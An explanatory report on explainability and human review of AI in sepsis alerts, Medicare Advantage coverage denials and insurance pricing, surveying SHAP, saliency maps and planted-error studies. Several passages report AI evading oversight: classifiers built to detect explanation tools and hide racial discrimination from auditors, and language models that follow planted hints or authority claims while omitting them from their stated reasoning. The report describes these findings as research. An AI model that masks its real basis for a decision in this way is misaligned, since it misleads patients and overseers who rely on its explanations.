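# Explainability and human oversight of AI in clinical decision support, claims processing and pricing

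## The three uses, and what explanation and human review mean in each

Hospitals and insurers in the United States use software to estimate how ill a patient may become, how long her treatment should last and what her insurance should cost. Explainability is the degree to which a person can say why the software produced a particular output. Human oversight means that people check the outputs and can overrule them. Both matter most when somebody challenges a decision, because someone then has to explain why the hospital or insurer acted as it did and who made the choice.

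Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a patient-specific risk score, alert or recommendation. Claims processing is how an insurer decides whether to pay and how much. It includes prior authorization, in which the insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay. Pricing means calculating the premium, the amount a customer pays for cover.

People often confuse two separate problems. A model may be opaque, meaning that a person cannot follow how it gets from inputs to output, because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. The human review may also exist in name only, because the doctor who signed the decision lacked the information, time, competence or authority to decide differently. Either problem can occur without the other. If a physician signs fifty cases an hour without reading them, no review has taken place, even if the software is a one-page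 checklist. Opaque software, on the other hand, does not prevent a physician from going through the chart afresh and accounting for her own decision.

Use of AI is already widespread. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) cites the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, in which 81% of physicians reported using AI, though that figure covers AI in general, not risk scores in particular. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026), a chapter from the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers use AI to varying degrees in pricing, claims processing and the review of care.

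### One patient, three decisions

A hypothetical 80-year-old woman lives alone and belongs to a Medicare Advantage plan, the form of Medicare that private insurers run. She arrives at an emergency department with a broken hip and a slight fever.

The hospital's record system soon begins scoring her risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A common tool is the Epic Sepsis Model, from the records company Epic. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that 731 hospitals were using its second version in August 2025. It calculates a score from 0 to 100 for every adult in the emergency department or on a ward every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day. Staff don't need to look at most scores, but if one passes the hospital's threshold, a nurse or doctor gets an alert and decides whether to order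 cultures and antibiotics or to check the patient and take no further action.

Clinicians are usually right to move on after an alert. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, Wong and colleagues found that a hospital would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case it caught within the following 12 hours. A false alarm takes up a few minutes and may leave clinicians less attentive to the next alert, but a patient can die if sepsis is missed, and these thresholds miss four in ten cases.

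She recovers, and now needs a few weeks in a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that provides daily nursing or therapy. The hospital asks her insurer for prior authorization. After she moves, the insurer keeps checking whether to continue paying. At this stage, the software produces a forecast. The Association of Health Care Journalists describes one such tool as producing an assessment of mobility and cognition, an estimated length of stay and a discharge date. Case managers see the forecast, but a medical director makes the formal decision. The medical director is a physician whom the insurer employs or contracts to decide whether care is medically necessary. A decision to deny, reduce or end coverage is called an adverse determination.

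Ross and Herman's *Denied by AI* (STAT, 2023) describes the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder. An algorithm from the contractor naviHealth estimated that she could leave her nursing home after 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on day 17. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director had cited the estimate in asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. Walter lived alone, which matters greatly in deciding whether a person with one working arm can go home. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026) notes that discharge tools rarely have data on a patient's support at home. A naviHealth tool, nH Predict, later became the subject of lawsuits.

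Medicare Advantage insurers received nearly 53 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million of them, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. That is about 145,000 requests a day. A spokesman for the insurer CVS Health told The Epoch Times that the company approves more than 95% of eligible requests within 24 hours, many of them instantly. This is the company's own claim, and it covers only approvals.

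A mistaken denial is expensive for the patient. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports that traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a skilled nursing stay in 2023, and that an initial denial delayed care after a hospital stay by an average of five to six days. A patient whose coverage ends mid-stay can pay for the rest herself or leave. KFF Health News' *Nursing Home Surprise* reports that Patricia Maynard faced that choice after a hip replacement, while she was in too much pain to walk.

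It is harder to establish how often the denials are mistaken. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the federal health department's inspector general, covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of the requests. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those appealed. Out of every 100 requests, then, about ten were denied and never appealed. The inspector general takes the reversals as a sign that some patients were wrongly refused. KFF adds that an insurer may reverse a denial on appeal because losing before an independent reviewer would hurt its public quality rating. Both explanations could be true, but neither shows how many of the unappealed denials were justified.

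The patient's car insurance then comes up for renewal. Car insurance is a better example of pricing than her health insurance, where models mostly help to forecast the costs of a whole plan. A Medicare Advantage plan charges its members in an area the same premium, and the Affordable Care Act limits individual health premiums to a few factors such as age, location and tobacco use. The car insurer's computer takes her age, address, vehicle and claims history and returns a price almost at once, usually without any employee seeing it. The insurer's actuaries made the formal decision months earlier, when they settled the formula that now applies to every customer. An error of 5% on a $2,000 premium is $100 for one customer, but $20 million a year across 200,000 customers.

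### How the systems turn past cases into an output

The oldest systems apply fixed rules written by a person, such as approving a knee scan if the patient has had six weeks of physiotherapy and still has pain. Past cases influence a rule only through its author's experience. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* notes that insurers have long used such decision trees to generate approvals, and distinguishes them from newer products that learn from historical claims.

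Regression is the simplest way to learn from cases. The analyst chooses the inputs, and an algorithm finds the weights that best fit past outcomes. In logistic regression, which estimates the chance of a yes-or-no event, the inputs x and weights b give a sum, z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, and the risk is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The first Epic Sepsis Model was a penalized logistic regression, in which the fitting procedure discourages large weights so that inputs with little predictive value have little effect on the result. Insurance pricing commonly uses a related model that multiplies factors instead of adding them. For example, a base rate of $900, times 1.15 for the area and 0.90 for a clean record, gives $931.50. Anyone with the weights can redo these calculations by hand.

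A tree ensemble gives up the regression's single weight for each input in exchange for accuracy. One tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions (is the heart rate above 110? is the patient over 65?) that ends in a number. In gradient boosting, the method behind the second Epic model, the algorithm fits a small tree to past cases, fits the next tree to the errors that remain, and repeats this perhaps hundreds of times. The output depends on the sum of all the trees. Heart rate no longer has one weight, because its effect depends on the answers to the other questions. The boosted model outperformed the regression in all four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, but the two versions also differed in their inputs and local tuning, so the trees may not account for all of the improvement.

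Neural networks, which suit images, pass the inputs through layers of weighted sums, with a simple nonlinear step after each layer. Training adjusts the weights, often millions or more, to reduce error on past cases. A language model is a very large neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text. It writes prose, such as a summary of a patient's file or a draft letter. The Becker's Hospital Review article *27% of health systems pay for commercial AI licenses* reports Epic's statement that about 1,000 hospitals use its tool for drafting appeals against denied claims. Developers can also combine types of model, as in an early pilot listed in the review *Transforming sepsis management*, where a language model supplies some of the inputs to a sepsis predictor.

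The output itself needs interpreting, whatever the method. One hospital system tested a vendor's sepsis model that used the same 0-to-100 scale, and a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

### Four meanings of "explanation"

Someone who asks for an explanation may want a general account of how the system works, including what data it uses, how its developers trained it and what it predicts. They may want an attribution, which identifies which inputs affected a particular output and by how much. They may want a justification, which explains why the decision is correct under a policy or a medical criterion. Or they may want a counterfactual, which describes what would have had to be different for the result to change.

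Suppose the woman with the broken hip receives this invented letter.

> We will stop paying for your nursing facility stay after day 17. Our software compared you with similar patients and estimated a stay of 16.6 days. Your walking score shortened the estimate by 3.1 days, your memory test shortened it by 1.2 days, and your age lengthened it by 0.9 days.

Every figure in the letter could be accurate, and it would still give no reason for ending her coverage. It is an attribution with a sentence of general account in front. Medicare covers skilled nursing stays based on need. One model denial paragraph from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, begins: "Medicare covers medically necessary skilled care needed on a daily basis." The estimate of 16.6 days is how long patients like her tend to stay. She might walk well for her age, which shortens the estimate, but have an infected wound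 that a nurse must treat every day, which keeps her covered. The estimate would support the denial only if coverage ended when the typical patient goes home, and Medicare has no such rule. Since January 2024, federal rules have required the plans to decide based on each patient's own circumstances, as KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* reported before they took effect.

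In a justification, the insurer would instead tell the patient that since March 14 she has needed help only with washing and dressing, which does not take a nurse or therapist, so she no longer meets the requirement of daily skilled care. Her doctor can check that against the chart and contest it. CMS's *Notice Instructions for the Detailed Explanation of Non-Coverage (DENC)* require the insurer to fill in similar details: facts about the patient's current functioning and progress, the Medicare guideline she fails to meet and how she fails it, and any plan policy the insurer applied. A reason code, which is a short stated reason for a decision or price, can also serve as a brief justification. For example, CMS has a code for nursing facility claims, SN502, for records that do not show skilled services often enough to count as "daily", and it cites the regulation alongside the code.

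But the patient may never see that much detail. Under CMS's *FFS & MA NOMNC/DENC*, she first gets a notice that her services are ending, and she gets the detailed explanation only if she asks for a fast independent review.

A counterfactual can describe the model or the coverage policy, and the two kinds are easy to confuse. For example, the model's estimate would have been 19 days if the patient's walking score had been lower. Under the policy, the insurer would have had to keep paying if there had been a record of daily wound care. Only the counterfactual about the policy helps the patient's appeal. For ordinary denials of a service or payment, CMS's *Form Instructions for the Notice of Denial of Medical Coverage (or Payment)* require something similar, a specific explanation of the information the plan would need to approve coverage.

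Attribution is still useful. Someone may deny a claim because of a forecast and find a good justification afterwards, which hides the forecast's role. An investigator who suspects this will want to know what the software produced and who saw it. In pricing, attribution and justification overlap more because the formula is itself the insurer's rule. "15% more for your area" both identifies the input and states the policy. It doesn't show whether 15% is the right figure, and establishing that takes evidence about many customers.

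### What a human can review

Human review, in the full sense, means that a person examines a case and has the information, time, competence and authority to decide differently from the system. An organisation can review every case this way, or only the exceptions that some rule picks out. Or it can have people examine the model as a whole by comparing its outputs with what happened to thousands of patients or customers, which is valuable but does not give any individual a review of their own case.

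For coverage decisions, the usual arrangement is for software to approve the clear cases and send every proposed denial to a clinician. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, favour this split because most requests end in approval. At 2024 volumes, physicians would review 4.1 million cases instead of 53 million, and they would review the decisions where an error would hurt the patient. Mello and colleagues worry, however, that if a tool has already selected the evidence and written a summary recommending denial, the physician may start from that answer. The tendency to accept a system's output against other evidence is called automation bias. To reduce this risk, they want complex cases to reach the reviewer without such a summary. Time is also a constraint. CMS estimates that preparing a detailed explanation of non-coverage,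 including the search for records, takes 1.25 hours, so a medical director who spends two minutes on a case is not doing that work.

Sepsis alerts are review by exception, and their weakness is that the software doesn't prompt clinicians to reconsider a patient with a low score. Clinicians still examine that patient in the normal course of care, a safeguard that claims departments lack. Hospitals also need to review the model as a whole. Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 hospital encounters and found that the score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another. No doctor could have learned that from her own patients, however carefully she checked each alert. A survey by the federal government's health technology office (ASTP, 2025) found that most hospitals using predictive AI evaluated models for accuracy and bias, but fewer did so for all or most of their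 models.

In pricing, people normally review only the model as a whole, not individual quotes. A clerk who read each quote would have little to weigh and nothing like a patient's chart to consult. In most states, an insurer must also charge according to the rates it has filed with the regulator, so lowering one customer's price out of sympathy would break the rules. A customer can have a wrong address or accident record corrected, but any other human judgment about her price was made before she asked for a quote.

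### Deposition

If the patient sues, her lawyers will want to question whoever ended her coverage in a deposition, where a witness answers questions under oath before trial. Usually, lawyers for both sides attend and a court reporter records every word. The witness generally has to answer even if their own side's lawyer objects. In US federal courts, the default limit is one day of seven hours. Lawyers use the transcript to argue that the case needs no trial, or to confront a witness who later changes their account.

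Software cannot be questioned under oath. A court can obtain its code and logs, and an expert can testify about how it works, but these do not establish whether the medical director opened the therapy notes, how long she spent on them, or whether she believed she was free to extend the stay. If the dispute depends on what the decision-maker considered, someone who was there has to testify. The patient's lawyers can also depose the company itself, which must choose a representative and prepare that person to testify to what the organisation knows. The representative can describe how the forecast reaches the medical director's screen, but only the director can say what she made of it on March 17.

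The reviewer may well not remember the decision when she is deposed, which can be years and thousands of cases later. She will depend on the decision record, which contains the inputs, model version, output, reviewer, reasons and time. If the only reason recorded is "estimated stay 16.6 days", she can truthfully testify that she saw the estimate, but she still has to find a Medicare criterion that the patient failed to meet.

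## Why a model's output does not come with reasons

When the only reason on file is "estimated stay 16.6 days", there is usually no better one in the software for a lawyer to find. Developers who fit a model to past outcomes keep any pattern that improves the match. Such a pattern can be reliable and still be a bad basis for deciding what happens to a patient.

In the best-known example, researchers in the 1990s trained models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*). One model learned to predict a lower risk for patients with asthma. These patients did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment more than made up for the extra danger. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have discharged asthmatic patients who needed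 that care to survive.

Past outcomes can also reflect people's judgments. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, discusses software that identifies plasma cells in bone marrow, where experienced haematologists disagree about borderline cells. A model trained on one person's labels learns that person's judgments. Forecasts of nursing home stays may have a similar problem. If some stays in the training data ended because an insurer stopped paying, an insurer that cites the estimate of 16.6 days as evidence of recovery is relying partly on its own industry's past payment decisions.

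### What a person can read in each kind of model

Regression models are the easiest to read. In a logistic regression for sepsis, a weight of 0.7 on fever means that fever roughly doubles the odds of sepsis, other inputs being equal, since e^0.7 is about 2. A doctor can see the weight and object to it. The researchers caught the asthma problem in the same way, because the model that contained it was a set of readable rules. They also had a neural network that predicted deaths more accurately, but decided not to use it on patients because they could not tell what similar patterns it had picked up.

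Even a readable weight is not a reason, because very different weights can produce the same predictions. Suppose a nursing home gives every patient two walking tests, and the two scores always match. A model that doubles the first score and ignores the second makes the same predictions as one that ignores the first and doubles the second. So does a model with weights of 5 and −3, in which doing well on the second test appears to count against the patient. Real scores match only roughly, but small accidents in the data can then determine which weights the model ends up with. The weights therefore do not show which test matters, even though anyone can follow the arithmetic.

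Tree ensembles are harder to explain. With 300 trees of three questions each, one patient's score depends on the answers to 900 questions. A person could check every answer and still not know why the total was high. A neural network doesn't even have questions to check, because most of its weights don't correspond to anything a doctor has a name for.

Analysts therefore turn to post-hoc explanations, accounts of a model's output that they produce afterwards with a second method.

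### Shapley values and a $160 premium

SHAP, a popular method for explaining a model's output, comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among players whose contributions overlap. Lundberg and Lee adapted it to models in 2017, treating the inputs as the players and the output as the winnings.

The analyst starts from a comparison case, such as another customer, and switches the inputs one at a time to the values of the person in question. Each switch may move the output. How far it moves can depend on which inputs have already switched, so the method averages over every possible order. The Shapley value of input i is

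φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here N is the set of all n inputs, S is a group of inputs that have already switched, and v(S) is the model's output after those switches. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The values always add up to the difference between the model's output for the person and its output for the comparison, which is much of their appeal.

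Suppose a car insurer charges $100, plus $60 only if the driver is both young and urban. A young urban driver pays $160 and asks why. One way to explain the price is to start with an older rural driver, who pays $100, and change one factor at a time. If age changes first, the price stays at $100 until location changes, so location gets the whole $60 increase. If location changes first, age gets the whole increase. Averaging the two orders assigns $30 to each factor.

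If we compare her with a young rural driver, who also pays $100, age is the same for both. Switching it therefore changes nothing in either order, and "urban" gets the whole $60.

| Comparison driver | Comparison price | Credit to "young" | Credit to "urban" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, rural | $100 | $30 | $30 |
| Young, rural | $100 | $0 | $60 |
| Older, urban | $100 | $60 | $0 |

All three rows correctly describe the same formula and price. Analysts often average over a sample of customers instead of choosing one, but the result then depends on the sample. If half the sample is older rural drivers and half is young rural drivers, "urban" gets $45 and "young" gets $15. An insurer that must give the customer a reason code could list either her address or her age first without changing her price.

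The credits also don't predict what would happen if she changed something. Moving to the country would save her $60, not the $30 that the first row seems to imply, and growing older would also save her $60. The two savings add up to $120, twice the surcharge, because the surcharge requires both factors and removing either one removes all of it.

Analysts have to make further choices with real models. A model with 40 inputs has about 1.1 trillion groups of inputs to evaluate, so the software has to approximate or use shortcuts that suit particular kinds of model. Switching inputs separately also creates impossible customers, such as an 18-year-old with 20 years of claim-free driving, for whom the model's output means little. Analysts can restrict the calculation to realistic combinations, but then an input that the formula ignores may receive credit because it correlates with one that the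 formula uses.

### Tests of post-hoc explanations

A simpler method removes each factor separately and records how far the price falls. For the young urban driver, it attributes $60 to each factor, while the Shapley calculation, which used an older rural driver for comparison, attributed $30 to each. The two methods measure different things, but someone who just wants to know why the price is high will see two conflicting explanations.

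Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, tested six explanation methods on eight predictive models and four real-world datasets, and found that the methods often disagreed, whatever the type of model or data. Of the practitioners they interviewed, 84% said they ran into this problem in their daily work, and the researchers found no principled way in which practitioners resolved it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training the model itself so that the explanation methods agree more. Users would then see fewer conflicting explanations, but agreement between two methods does not prove that either is right.

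A saliency map colours the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to the model, but some of these maps depend little on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed everything it had learned. A map that explains the model should then change completely, but those produced by two of the methods they tested, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, barely changed. These maps mostly highlighted edges in the image, which viewers easily mistake for an explanation because edges outline the objects. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM did respond to the randomisation, so the problem does not affect every method. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) later tested eight methods on chest X-rays, and each failed at least one of their checks.

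An explanation can also describe its model correctly and still depend on chance. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), Leo Breiman reported training a neural network 100 times on the same simple data, starting from different random weights. He got 32 distinct solutions with about the same error on new data, and each gave a different picture of how the inputs related to the outcome. An insurer could therefore replace its forecasting tool with an equally accurate one and find that the main "reason" given for a patient's short predicted stay had changed from her walking to her memory, though nothing about her had changed.

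A developer can deliberately build a model whose explanations mislead. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that discriminated by race when they scored real people. Explanation tools such as LIME and SHAP feed a model artificial cases, and the classifiers detected these cases and used a harmless input to score them instead. The explanations then often pointed to the harmless input. An auditor who has only the explanations could miss the discrimination, but comparing the decisions for real people of different races would reveal it.

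More recent work applies the same basic test to language models, changing something and checking whether the explanation changes accordingly. These models need no separate method to produce an explanation, since they will write one when asked.

### Language models that explain themselves

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. It often improves the answer, and it looks like a record of how the model reached it. Researchers call a rationale faithful if it correctly describes what produced the answer, and plausible if it reads well. Language models are trained on human writing, so they can easily produce plausible rationales.

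In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) used a second model to remove facts one by one from 30 medical exam questions. They then compared how much each fact affected a model's answers with how often the model's explanations mentioned it. In one question, about a 19-year-old woman who collapses at cheerleading practice and refuses food and fluids, her mental status on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, but the model's explanations never mentioned it. They almost always mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had much smaller effects. Across all 30 questions, the correlation between a fact's effect and how often explanations mentioned it was 0.30 for Claude and 0.34 for GPT-4o. These estimates are very uncertain because there were so few questions, and both models are now old.

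In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 exam questions. When they added a hint saying that a particular wrong option was correct, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 percentage points or more. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never acknowledged the hint in their explanations. Claude acknowledged it about half the time but followed it about as often as the others did.

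A mistaken diagnosis can spread from one progress note to the next until it looks like established history. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, used 8,627 questions to compare the effects of invented clinical evidence and a bare assertion of the wrong answer. The assertion was more persuasive, and GPT-5.4 adopted the wrong option in 49% of cases after it, compared with 21% after the invented evidence. Assertions from an authority moved GPT-5.4 by 71 points, compared with 4 points for assertions from the patient. In a claims file, an earlier reviewer's note that the patient "does not meet criteria" is an assertion from an authority, and the patient's own account of her needs might count for much less.

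Linzmayer and Elhadad also used 1,153 of the questions to check where the models disclosed the misleading line. It appeared in 81% to 98% of the reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before it responds, but in only 7% to 90% of the visible responses. GPT-5.4 did not mention the bare assertion in 87% of its responses, and 61% of those had adopted the wrong answer. A second language model used to detect corrupted decisions caught 78% of them, with 5% false alarms, when it had an open model's trace and guidance on what to look for. With only the visible responses, it caught at most 32%. The companies behind the leading commercial models withhold the full trace, so hospitals and insurers that use these models can read only the less informative text.

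Researchers have also tested whether the reasons a model gives affect its answer. Afolabi and colleagues deleted the facts that the models had cited from each question, one step at a time, and only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer. In a similar test on six models and 150 questions, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, found that the figure was 23.3%. They also found that the cited facts mattered less when the answer was right than when it was wrong, and they suspect that the models use shortcuts and make up the clinical reasoning afterwards.

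That may be true, but these low percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. In the premium example, removing either factor removed the whole surcharge. But when a patient has two findings that would each establish the diagnosis, deleting either one can leave the answer unchanged, and the test then counts both as irrelevant even if the model used both. Easy questions probably contain more of this redundant evidence, and models get easy questions right, which could explain at least some of the difference between right and wrong answers. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that deleting single steps misses such interactions and gives only a lower limit on the influence of the stated reasons.

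Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, avoid part of this difficulty by testing whether a model's rationale reflects changes in the patient's details. They changed clinical details in exam questions, such as the patient's age, or turned "reports fever" into "does not report fever". In one case they changed "acute" mountain sickness to "chronic", and the model still explained how to treat the acute kind. Across 11 open models, the answer stayed the same and the rationale did not mention the new detail after 72.9% of such changes. Two clinicians reviewed 197 altered questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so an unchanged answer was not usually a mistake. But even when the answer still holds, a doctor who had just learned that the patient was 8 rather than 70 would be expected to mention it.

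Xu and colleagues then damaged the rationales by cutting them short, deleting steps or swapping key words, and had the models continue from the damaged text. Accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points for 11 of the 14 models. The researchers call the rationales "decorative", meaning that the text does not drive the answer. This is a weaker criticism than calling them unfaithful, because a decorative rationale might still correctly describe how the model reached its answer by other means. Most of the models were small and all the questions were multiple choice, so the figures may not apply to a newer model that summarises a 300-page claims file.

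*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects many such results from outside medicine. In one, researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate with other calculations, but when asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. Barez and colleagues also used a language model to sort 1,000 papers on chain of thought. It classified 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI as relying on the written steps as a true account of the model's reasoning.

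Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply to an earlier version of that paper that a rationale can be incomplete without being false. No short text could list everything that happens inside a large network. They ran other tests on rationales that had failed the hint test, such as replacing the whole text with three dots to see whether the answer changed. For some models, more than half of these supposedly unfaithful rationales passed at least one other test. Sampling more rationales also made models more likely to mention some hints. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, one model had nearly a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was hidden in the formatting of the question.

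The distinction between unfaithful and incomplete explanations is useful to researchers studying how models work, but it is less reassuring to a patient, who gets one letter, not sixteen. If a reviewer's old note tipped the recommendation against her and the letter omits it, she will dispute the wrong facts in her appeal, whichever term applies.

### Running an old decision again

When an explanation is doubtful, an expert can experiment on the model. The patient's expert could enter her file again, correct the walking score and see whether the recommendation changes. To do this, the expert first has to reproduce the original output.

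A regression or a tree ensemble gives the same output whenever it is run on the same inputs, so a past result can be reproduced if someone has kept the exact model and inputs. The vendor may have retrained the model since then, and staff may have corrected the patient's chart, so a decision record has to preserve the model and inputs as they were when the decision was made.

Chance also affects a language model's output. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws the less likely ones. Bolla and colleagues asked their models each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7. Depending on the model, the answers agreed 73% to 96% of the time, but the lists of key clinical factors had only about 3% to 14% of their items in common. Differences in wording may explain some of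 this low overlap, since the longer explanations resembled each other much more closely. Even so, someone who asks the model again for its reasons may well get the same answer with a different list of factors.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the software take the most likely piece every time, but the output often still varies. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how many other requests they are handling at once, and a tiny difference can change a word and then everything after it. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) sent one model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different texts. They also showed that engineers can fix this, though the model then runs more slowly. A customer who rents a model over the internet depends on the provider to make the fix.

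Providers also change the models. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave GPT-4 the same tasks in March and June 2023. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while the product name stayed the same. If an insurer recorded only the product name, nobody can later tell which version assessed the claim, and the provider may have withdrawn that version.

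Suppose the exact version of the model is still available, and it recommends denial in three out of ten runs on the patient's file. A single new run would probably result in approval, but that wouldn't prove the original record false. A hundred new runs would show that the recommendation against her was largely a matter of chance, which she couldn't have learned from even a faithful explanation of the original output.

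### Interpretable models, validation and aspirin

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, thinks hospitals and courts should stop using opaque models rather than try to explain them. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it matched the model in every case, it would be equivalent to the model, and the original would be unnecessary. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time misdescribes one case in ten, and the person reading it can't tell which.

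Rudin disputes the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. She argues that the difference tends to be small or absent for data in tables with meaningful columns, once analysts have prepared the data properly. Her examples include a list of three rules, based on age, sex and prior offences, that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that may use more than 130 items. Caruana and colleagues predicted pneumonia deaths with a readable model about as accurately as with a large tree ensemble. The second Epic Sepsis Model's advantage over the first is poor evidence against Rudin, because Epic changed more than the type of model and the comparison included no modern readable model. Her case is weaker for X-rays and free text, which have no such columns.

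A readable model would help a patient most when the insurer has the wrong facts about her. She could see that the insurer had recorded her as walking unaided, enter the correct score and show that the forecast rises from 16.6 days to, say, 21, but she could not use the model to show that she needs 21 days.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) recommend nearly the opposite in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. They agree that post-hoc explanations are unreliable for individual cases, but they would keep the opaque models and test them thoroughly on many patients. A saliency map that highlights part of a lung on an X-ray, for example, looks the same whether the model responded to signs of pneumonia or to a quirk of the scanner. The doctor has to guess which, and will tend to assume that the model used the signs she would have looked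 for. Ghassemi and her colleagues still think explanation methods can help developers find faults in a model as a whole. Gitau adds that a pathologist who knows which part of an image a model relied on still does not know how far to trust it, and wants models to report their uncertainty accurately and pass doubtful cases to an expert.

Testing a tool on many patients catches problems that no individual explanation would, such as a sepsis threshold that suits one health system and not another. But the results are averages. If a forecast of length of stay is accurate to within three days for 90% of patients, it is off by more than that for one in ten, and a patient cannot tell from the overall figure whether she is one of them. Results for people like her would be more useful. If tests show that the tool underestimates stays for people over 80 who live alone, a patient in that group has a good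 argument against relying on it in her case, but she can make it only if somebody ran that test and will let her see the results.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London questions the demand for explanations from software, since medicine often does without them. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before they knew how it worked, and that they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Medicine also has a long history of convincing theories that led to useless or harmful treatments. London would rather have good evidence that a system performs its particular task well than a satisfying explanation of how it does so.

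This is persuasive about drugs, but drug trials and accuracy tests measure different things. A trial of aspirin compares people who took it with people who did not, so it tests what happens when a doctor gives it. Testing a forecast's accuracy doesn't show what happens when an insurer acts on it. The pneumonia model was accurate about asthmatics, but using it to decide whom to send home would have killed some of them. London's own standard is evidence for the particular task, so an insurer would have to study what happens to patients whose coverage ends on the predicted day.

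Not knowing how a treatment works is also different from not being able to say why a patient should have it. A psychiatrist who prescribes lithium can point to the diagnosis, earlier episodes and trial results. A medical director who has read the chart can give similar reasons, even if she has also seen an opaque forecast. The patient can then contest those reasons without knowing anything about the model. The young urban driver has no separate reasons to contest, because the formula alone determines her premium. Rudin's demand for a formula that people can read matters most for her, since reading the formula is the only way she could find out that moving house would save her $60 and not $30.

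## Experiments on people who review AI recommendations

A medical director who has read the chart can give her own reasons for a decision, but she might still have agreed with the software if it had been wrong. Researchers test whether reviewers catch such errors by giving qualified people cases with known answers, along with recommendations that are sometimes deliberately wrong. Most participants have been clinicians, and most of the tasks have been diagnoses.

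### Planted errors

In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested grade for how suspicious the image looked. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly:

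| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misgraded more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. Wrong suggestions don't account for all of the drop in accuracy, because right suggestions can also prevent mistakes that radiologists would have made alone. Separating the two effects requires a comparison with people who saw no suggestion.

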